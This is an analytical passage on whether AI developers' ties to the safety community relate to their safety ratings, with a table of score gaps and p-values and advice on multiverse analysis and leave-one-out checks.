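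The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, is part of the safety community. Its panel includes David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Robert Trager, who works with the Centre for the Governance of AI. The grades therefore come from people with ties to some of the developers and a stake in the methods those developers use. A reviewer may understand Anthropic's tests better because she knows the people who designed them, or may think good testing means the kind her colleagues do. Either would raise the grades of strongly tied developers and inflate the gap.

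The grades still deserve some weight, because the institute publishes the evidence it gives to reviewers, and that evidence differs greatly between developers. For Meta, it lists outside tests by several named organisations, while for xAI's Grok 4.1 it found none specified in the model's documentation. But the index also rewards disclosure. Meta answered the institute's survey for the 2026 edition and xAI did not, so part of xAI's low grade may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of testing.

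Some of the evidence behind the grades also overlaps with the measures of ties. The entry on outside testing lists tests by the American and British government institutes for OpenAI, and by the British one for Anthropic. Comparing these grades under the testing-agreement measure therefore partly means comparing cooperation with an institute to itself. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum also overlaps with the grades, because the evidence on Google DeepMind mentions an earlier laboratory trial that the Forum coordinated and helped to pay for.

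Two other ratings can be used to check whether the pattern depends on one grader. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The twelve include all seven developers. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rated risk assessment at six of the seven, giving Anthropic 44%, OpenAI 32%, Google DeepMind 29%, and Meta, Microsoft and xAI 1% each.

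| Measure at the end of 2024 | Gap in policy scores, seven developers | p-value | Gap in AI Lab Watch scores, six developers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's signature | 10.8 points | 0.057 | 34.0 points | 0.050 |
| Any executive's signature | 4.7 points | 0.429 | 20.4 points | 0.500 |
| US testing agreement | 14.9 points | 0.048 | 30.0 points | 0.067 |
| Forum membership | 8.0 points | 0.143 | 20.4 points | 0.500 |

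A researcher who wanted a striking result could report only that developers with a US testing agreement scored 15 points higher, with a p-value of 0.048. No other result in the table has a p-value below 0.05, and this one depends on a partly contaminated measure. The order of events is also wrong, at least for Anthropic, which published its first testing policy in 2023, a year before it signed the agreement. A researcher who used executives' signatures instead would have found a 5-point gap, which chance could easily produce.

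A more basic limitation of the policy scores is that they rate promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its policy committed the company to sharing test results. They say they ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind, unlike other graders, because Meta's policy sets out specific threat scenarios while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. A company can therefore raise its score by writing a firmer policy, without running another test.

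The two ratings are also not independent of the AI safety community in any useful sense. Stelling and her colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit concerned with managing AI's catastrophic risks, and AI Lab Watch grades companies on what they do to avert such risks. Agreement between the three graders gives some protection against one grader's mistakes, but very little against assumptions they all share. A better outcome measure for a real study would be a list of the tests each developer ran before each release, coded by someone who doesn't know which developer is which.

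### A routine for reporting the result

The researcher should choose one main measure before looking at data on testing, and post a dated record of the choice where it cannot be changed later. For these seven developers, the executive-signature rule is the best candidate, because it is uncontaminated and, unlike the staff measure, produces a weakly tied group. It also happens to give the smallest gap, or the joint smallest, in every rating above. Its lack of contamination does not explain the small gaps, because the chief-executive rule uses the same uncontaminated list and gives some of the largest gaps.

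The completed codebook should appear with the result. A reader who thinks xAI's two signatures came too late to count can then move xAI to the weakly tied group and see the July 2026 gap in grades rise from 0.60 to 1.30.

The researcher should then repeat the analysis under every measure that a reasonable critic might have preferred. The psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues named this approach "multiverse analysis" in 2016, because each combination of choices produces its own version of the study. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a similar method, specification-curve analysis, which plots the results from smallest to largest and shows which choices produced each one. Four measures, two dates and three ratings would give 24 combinations. Some would have no result, because a measure may leave one group empty, and the researcher should list these too.

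The researcher should leave out weak measures, such as attendance at the Bletchley Park session, even if they would make the set look more thorough. The researcher should also avoid simply counting how many results agree. All twelve gaps for the latest edition of the index and the two other ratings are positive, but they are far from independent because they reuse the same few companies.

Simonsohn and his colleagues also test all the results together, and a simple version of that test can be used here. The four gaps in the policy scores average 9.6 points. Of the 5,040 possible ways to shuffle the seven scores among the developers, only 48, or about 1%, give an average at least that high. This p-value can fall below 1/21 because the four measures together place the developers on a scale instead of splitting them into two groups. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation for the overall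 pattern, but the test cannot distinguish ties to the safety community from anything else the top-scoring companies have in common.

The report should name the developers that most affect the result. The researcher can find them by leaving companies out and recalculating. Here they are Anthropic and OpenAI, which have by far the highest policy scores and count as strongly tied under all four measures. Without them, the gap in policy scores falls from 10.8 points to 1.8 under the chief-executive rule and from 8.0 to 3.3 under Forum membership. Under the executive rule, it reverses to −1.5. Under the testing-agreement measure, no strongly tied developer is left to compare. An accurate summary would be that Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger written policies than the other five developers, and that among those five, ties and policy scores have no consistent relationship.
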